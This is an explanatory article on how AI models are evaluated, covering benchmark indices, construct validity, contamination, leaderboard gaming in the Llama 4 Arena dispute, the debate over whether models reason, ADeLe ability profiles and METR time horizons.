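Question benchmarks are cheap to run, so they can include thousands of questions, which narrows the margin of error. They show well what a model knows and whether it can solve short problems, but a model that passes an accounting exam might still lose track halfway through closing a firm's books. Agent tasks test that kind of work directly, but they cost more to run and their results depend heavily on the harness. Some researchers summarise the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability,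 usually 50%.

In expert probing, specialists work without a fixed list of tasks, looking for whatever they can get the model to do. OpenAI reports that experts testing Astra without its usual safeguards found it could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected web browsers. Such a finding can show that something is possible, but not how often the model would succeed.

Preference votes measure which answers people like. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Voting works for requests with no right answer, such as a wedding speech. It works less well when voters cannot check the facts, because they may prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident to a correct one that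 is badly written.

Unlike these methods, a randomised trial can show whether people work better with AI. Researchers might assign accountants at random to work with or without a model, then compare their speed and errors. Random assignment matters because accountants who choose to use AI may already be faster than the rest. The result also includes the time people spend checking the model's work, which a benchmark leaves out. But trials take a long time, so the model may be out of date when the results appear. Each trial also measures the effect of only one product on one group of people.

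### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark covers everything, and old ones stop being useful when all the leading models score close to 100%, which is called saturation. Researchers therefore combine benchmarks. The simplest method is to average the scores, but this fails when models were tested on different benchmarks, because 60% on a hard benchmark may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one.

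Item response theory deals with this problem. Psychologists and educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Its basic formula gives the probability P of a right answer:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability increases. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

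The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so P becomes the expected score. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI, the first benchmark in the ARC series, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, which corresponds to an expected score of 72%. A model with an ability of 140 has an expected score of 25%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so it separates the two models much less, with expected scores of 59% and 39%.

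Epoch estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together from all the scores it has, because neither is known in advance. When models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other, which lets Epoch compare models tested on only one of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval for its ability.

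The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gringras and Salahshoor found a gap of about 10 points between the models in published papers and the best available, which is about half the difference between those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers may publish only their best scores or train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch tries to limit selective reporting by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field, and a model's ECI can change when Epoch adds data about other models. The index also leaves out preference ratings because it requires scores between 0 and 1.

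The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now at version 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. The index is easier to understand than the ECI, but the weights are the company's own judgement, and a buyer who needs a model only for coding might choose very different ones. The average can also hide large differences between categories. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. Critics of single scores would rather publish a profile of separate abilities.

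Artificial Analysis replaces its tests as models improve, so scores from different versions of the tests are not comparable. When it introduced version 4.0, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, although the models had not become worse.

Combining tests can also hide a large change in one ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of this index and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, but on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Someone who looked only at the index would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

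## Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used collection of 23 difficult tasks for language models, includes one named Geometric Shapes. Each question gives the model some SVG, a code that describes a drawing as points and lines, and asks what shape the code would draw. A model can often find the answer by counting lines, since a closed figure with three straight sides must be a triangle. A model that knows plenty of geometry can still fail by misreading the code. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests that the task draws on formula parsing, spatial reasoning and common sense. A high score shows that a model can name shapes from drawing code, but people who know only the task's name may think it shows much more.

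Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s because they wanted to measure traits such as openness to experience, which, unlike height, can't be measured directly. They look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. The questions should cover the whole ability, so a geometry test should not ask only about triangles. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less with scores on tests of different abilities. If models' geometry scores rose and fell exactly with their history trivia scores, the geometry test would not be measuring anything specific to geometry. Scores should also predict how well the test-taker does outside the test.

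### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark makers provide such evidence. The study started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Searching the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A small OpenAI model then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these, kept 445, and recorded how each benchmark's makers defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

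| What the makers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Sampled tasks at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The first figure overstates how many benchmarks have an agreed definition. Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that most researchers would accept. For sampling, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Students sit it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep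 the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore does not predict how the model would handle harder arithmetic.

Their eight recommendations follow from these gaps. Designers should define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample tasks that represent the whole ability, and explain the drawbacks of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and argue that the result is valid. Keeping other skills from affecting the score is hard. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed format such as JSON, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses the point. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately or letting the model try again.

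When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are imprecise. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally. It is good evidence about habits in academic research, but weaker for the few dozen tests that people cite when they argue about AI.

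### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Since any single benchmark may be flawed, Kearns tried to estimate abilities from many scores together. The data covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models until March 2025.

Factor analysis, the usual method in psychology, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

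x = Lf + e

Here x lists a model's scores, f its hidden abilities, L the weight of each ability in each task, and e the errors peculiar to each task. When Kearns fitted this equation, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. That factor tended to rise with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. An earlier team had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns suspected that the factor mostly reflected size. Larger models tended to do better on every task, so tasks with very different names gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.64.

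Kearns therefore changed the model to let size influence the abilities directly and to assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. The large factor then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One is associated with counting and simple parsing, one with short chains of reasoning and detecting sarcasm, and one with keeping track of many steps. Geometric Shapes had no factor of its own and depended about equally on the first two.

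This result seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve. Kearns credits it to including size, but a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task that the model had not used. The new method had a smaller error than an existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the existing one. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 64% of the time. About 70% of the difference came from a single task. The study gives good reason to doubt that each task name corresponds to a separate ability, but it does not establish what the real abilities are.

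### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, where popular questions circulate. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a likely case. Models did significantly worse on new problems that other researchers wrote in the same style, and Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores.

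Even training on material that resembles a test can raise scores a great deal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the voting site Chatbot Arena. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the same source. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data. It improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

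Designers can keep some questions secret or generate new ones for each test. They can also put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the test file so that developers can find the file and leave it out of training.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in answer keys limit how high a model can legitimately score. If about 16% of the official answers are wrong, as with the physics questions that reviewers checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 84%. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the easiest way to match a wrong official answer is to have seen it before.

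Such errors distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and 16% of the answers in the key are wrong at random. The models will score about 76% and 67%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model is still ahead. The ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also held after its faulty tasks were corrected.

### Saturation

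In MNIST, a classic benchmark, programs identify handwritten digits. The best methods now get about 99.87% right, which is 13 mistakes in 10,000 images. At that accuracy, a program that leads by two or three images may have been lucky, or may have matched a few mistakes in the answer key.

Saturation can make a whole collection of tests obsolete. The OpenLLM Leaderboard had evaluated 4,576 models when it closed. Its creators explained that its six benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and agent skills newer models had gained.

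A saturated test still shows that models can do its tasks, and a stricter scoring rule can sometimes separate the models again, as the floor does on Humanity's First Exam. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the group's benchmark designers argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems. One of Epoch's newer benchmarks consists of unsolved maths research problems, which initially have no published answers for a model to memorise.

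### Meta's Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena dispute

Selective reporting can mislead people even when every published score is accurate. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. It was actually a version tuned for conversation. The ordinary version came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

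LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's match-ups. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

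Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued that the site's rules encouraged this kind of thing. They studied two million match-ups involving 243 models and found that developers could test several unreleased versions under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 such versions before the Llama 4 launch. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site.

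Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the top scorer is usually the one with the best luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, while four other models scored in between. The uncertainty was about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of ten identical entries would beat its true rating by about 16 points on average, and the best of 27 by about 21.

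Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate a much larger gain, though they put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this gain would vanish as new votes came in. An 11-point lead means winning only about 51.6% of match-ups.

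Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena sees no problem with developers picking the higher-scoring version, since it thinks a good benchmark should help them find their best model. But the version that visitors like best may not be the best at anything else. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address this cherry-picking, which he thought gave companies a strong incentive to game the system. The cherry-picking also hid how many attempts a high score had taken.

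Some of the disagreement was about labels. LMArena complained that the paper credited open models with only 8.8% of the activity on the site, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from models whose weights anyone can download, with 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy had been secret. LMArena said its rules had been public since March 2024, but promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

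The site, now named Arena, has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that developers tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also publishes its ranking code and a list of retired models. A developer that offers a model on the site shortly before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. But Arena still lets developers test several versions and gives them the results privately. It has not adopted the fixed limit or the full disclosure of scores that Singh and colleagues wanted. The stakes have also grown, since by June 2026 Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone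 uses*.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' charges, including that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. Its author, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, still thinks benchmarks have done more good than anyone could reasonably have expected, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who keep adjusting a system to improve its score end up fitting it to the test. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years.

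The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples of how benchmarks have influenced AI research. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network beat other methods by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and set off the deep learning boom. In both cases, rival schools of researchers could see from a common test which approach was working. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, agree that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning, but argue that the resulting focus on ever-larger models held back work on explaining how systems reach their answers and on reducing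 ethical and environmental harm.

Hardt also defends the rankings that benchmarks produce. In the conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) included their external validity, or whether the order of models holds up on other data, among the topics where the evidence challenges conventional wisdom. In a well-known example from 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same.

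A ranking can stay accurate despite a flaw that affects all the models about equally, such as random errors in an answer key, but it is less reliable when the flaw favours some models over others. The ImageNet systems had mostly learned from the same photographs, whereas developers of foundation models choose their own training data and rarely disclose all of it, so one model may have seen far more of a test than another. Maverick fell from second place to 32nd because its developer had tuned one version for the test and released another.

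### Is a ranking enough?

A reliable ranking could settle whether open models trail closed ones or whether this year's models are better than last year's, and it would help a firm choose between two products. But most people who argue about AI want to know what models can do, and even the top-ranked model may be unable to do a particular job, such as closing a firm's books. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported that, according to experts, popular tests revealed little about which questions a product could answer reliably or when it could safely replace a human specialist.

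Adding people to the ranking does not solve this. A person who passes a hard mathematics exam can usually do simpler mathematics too, so employers can reasonably draw conclusions from the result. Kearns warns against assuming the same of language models, which learn differently and may have seen the questions before. The ImageNet result helps little here because it compared programs with one another, not with people.

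Benchmarks can support absolute claims if the claims are narrow enough. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, despite probable contamination, and doubt it only as a test of logical reasoning in general. If a model solves 95% of newly written problems of the same kind, sceptics and enthusiasts can agree that it is good at school word problems, even if they still disagree about whether it can reason.

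## Can better tests settle whether language models reason?

A child who understands a word problem about apples should be able to solve the same problem with pears and different numbers. In October 2024, researchers at Apple tested whether language models can do this. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were probably imitating solutions from their training data. A second Apple paper, in June 2025, made a similar argument about newer models, and newspapers covered it. Critics soon found mistakes in the second paper, and Apple's researchers responded by pointing out errors in the criticism.

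### New numbers and small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. They also made some questions longer, such as one about the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate per minute falls after 10 minutes. The hardest version of that question adds another rate cut and a discount for large bills.

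Another set of questions included a clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
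|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, and some of the other drops in score may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Other researchers objected to the test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

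The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, by 32 points for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview, well beyond what sampling error would explain. But some of these clauses could also mislead a person. One question is how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The intended answer counts the donated items, but a reader might reasonably leave them out. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild with real understanding would not be confused by a change of names, but they did not test any schoolchildren. Jia and Liang had tested their distracting sentences on people and showed that people were much harder to mislead than the software.

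### Four puzzles of growing size

By 2025, developers were selling reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used puzzles because they could make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules.

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is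 there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists.

On the smallest puzzles, models did about as well or better without the extra reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit, and giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

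An abrupt collapse can have an undramatic cause. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle would be:

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but rarely with eight, even though it is no worse at any single move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors to explain how solution length limits what such models can learn.

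Compounding errors do not explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point regardless of the tower's height. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The researchers suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

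### Which objections held

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse.

One of Lawsen's objections was plainly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted it as a failure when models did not solve these puzzles. They removed the puzzles from a revised version of the paper. They said this did not affect their main findings, because most models had already failed with three pairs.

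*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on crossings that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, and could even take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That crossing takes almost 200 trips, but it is easy once the player sees that two pairs can cross and one pair can row back to fetch the next, with everyone staying beside their own agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

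Lawsen's objection about output limits was much weaker. A model can write only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments, and a long list of moves might not fit. By Lawsen's own corrected arithmetic, a move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk tower. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen then suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some unfinished lists but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also kept each answer short by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks.

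Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always got it right. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the models to a student who uses software in an integration exam. Both have a point, but their points concern different abilities. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method or can reproduce it, while listing 255 moves shows that it can carry out the method without losing its place.

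The exchange improved the evidence. Apple dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than twelve disks, and Lawsen corrected the token count. But each side wrote that its conclusion still stood.

All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. On Kelly and colleagues' Humanity's First Exam, the best current models were nearly always right on a single try, and most wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Current agents can also write and run a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, so the number of disks hardly matters to someone who only wants the solution.

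### How ADeLe rates questions and models

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", which measures how much reasoning a question demands and how much a model can supply. Apple's critics and defenders mostly treated whether models can reason as a yes-or-no question. Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the paper in *Nature*.

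The method starts with 18 rubrics, written instructions for rating a question from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each level comes with three examples. A question about someone who looks for a marble where she left it, not knowing it has been moved, might get a 4 for understanding other people's minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

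OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. This produced 289,944 ratings.

Next, the researchers gave the questions to 15 models. For each rubric, they plotted how often each model succeeded at each level, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. Success falls as the level rises, and they define a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test repeated its hardest questions many times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the model would do no worse at any level.

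The 18 abilities make up a model's profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of a new question. In a simplified example with four abilities, Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with a profile of (1,2,4,2) and a question with demands of (0,4,1,0). The model has more than enough of three abilities, but it has only 2 of the second, where the question demands 4. The comparison therefore predicts that the model will probably fail and identifies the second ability as the reason.

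To make their predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical program for each model to learn from the ratings which questions that model tends to get right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gave higher odds of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. ADeLe's average score across the models, with more weight on the stronger ones, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

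Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

### Were both sides partly right?

Zhou and colleagues use ADeLe to explain why tests of reasoning seem to contradict one another. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-level problems. On ADeLe's scales, the model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, while the olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5. People who each saw only one of the two scores could therefore disagree about whether the model can reason.

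Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) goes further and says the study has resolved a long-running debate, because both sides were partly right and AI can reason "but only to a point".

That explanation fits some of the sceptics' evidence better than the rest. An irrelevant clause makes it harder to pick out the relevant information, an ability that has its own rubric. Adding disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle mostly makes the task longer. Zhou and colleagues compare this kind of difficulty to an exercise of ten simple sums that must all be right, which is harder to pass than a single sum but needs no more mathematical ability.

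Changing the names and numbers in a question should not make it require more reasoning. If scores still fall, it is probably because the new version is less familiar. In ADeLe, unfamiliarity has its own rubric and counts as a source of difficulty separate from reasoning. The Apple team's main reason to doubt that a model reasons is its dependence on familiar examples. The two groups could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the drop is evidence against reasoning.

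### How far to trust the ratings

Since a language model rated the questions, the ratings might be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good). In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues also repeated the predictions with other models as raters, and with simpler ways of describing the questions. These are some of the AUROC scores:

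| Basis of the predictions | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 rubrics, rated by GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 18 rubrics, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 18 rubrics, rated by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The choice of rater matters little as long as the rater is reasonably capable. GPT-4o was both a rater and one of the 15 models tested, and it was the easiest of them to predict. It was still the easiest when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, which suggests that GPT-4o's role as rater doesn't explain the result.

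The list of abilities is less well supported. On new benchmarks, 18 rubrics predicted performance only somewhat better than a single rating of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predicted it almost as well as all 18. Good predictions therefore do not show that models have 18 separate abilities, or that "logical reasoning" is one of them. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of list is not that important, as long as researchers check how well it predicts performance. The team prefers a fixed list to factor analysis, the method Kearns adapted, because factors found in one generation of models may disappear in the next.

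The models are also old. The strongest of the 15 was OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often, so the researchers had too few hard questions to find their limits precisely. Current models would presumably get most of the set right. "Only up to a point" may still be true of them, but finding that point would take much harder questions. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build a new version.

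### Arguing over the word

ADeLe can show at what level a model starts to fail, but not how it gets the other answers right, so a sceptic can accept the model's whole ability profile and still think it is matching patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process of using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Both Apple papers also appeal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese follows rules for arranging Chinese symbols so well that he seems to know the language. If the argument is sound, right answers alone cannot prove understanding.

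Wrong answers do not prove that a language model cannot reason. Most people would probably lose track if they had to recite 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without seeing the pegs, and nobody would conclude that they cannot reason. Correct answers do not prove that a model can reason either, because a program of a few lines gets every move right and nobody thinks that the program reasons.

The requirement of a novel goal is easier to test. A GSM8K question with new numbers is hardly novel, but an unsolved mathematical problem qualifies because nobody has published a solution for a model to memorise. AI helped to produce the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Kelly and colleagues cite, so it can help reach goals that nobody had reached before. A sceptic can reply that the AI only recombined steps it had learned from other proofs. Mathematicians also recombine known steps, so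 the sceptic needs to say what else mathematicians do that the AI does not, and what result would show the difference. Studying the computation inside models might eventually help, but only if the two sides first agree on what they are looking for.

A firm that wants a model to close its monthly books does not have to wait until researchers settle whether language models reason. It needs to know whether an irrelevant note on an invoice will change the total the model calculates. It can test this by adapting the method of Mirzadeh and colleagues and adding such notes to invoices whose totals it already knows.

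## How did one chart become the common reference for the pace of AI?

Apple's researchers made the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, which made the task longer but left each move as easy as before. METR, a research non-profit, uses length as a general measure of difficulty. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. They estimate the task length, in human time, at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%, and call it the model's time horizon. On a chart where each step up is a doubling, the horizons of leading models since 2019 lie close to a straight line. Many people now cite that chart to show how fast AI is improving.

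Much of the chart's appeal comes from its unit, since most people understand two hours of work but few know what an ECI of 150 means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say the chart's key idea is to tie an abstract ability to something people can measure outside the test. The drawback is that METR needs a human time for every task, whereas Epoch AI can add almost any benchmark to its index. The chart also covers a very wide range, from GPT-2, with a horizon of about a second, to models that can do many hours of a programmer's work. It has served people with opposite aims, since Nguyen and Fithian think it has probably encouraged investors and say it helped campaigners who want to slow AI development.

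### From timed tasks to a curve

Each of METR's tasks comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. Longer ones include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier, and the longest are machine learning research problems that take a working day or more.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long, compared with 2 hours 20 minutes using an ordinary average. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

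Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time in place of question difficulty. Solving for t gives h(1/p − 1)^(1/β) as the horizon for any other success rate p.

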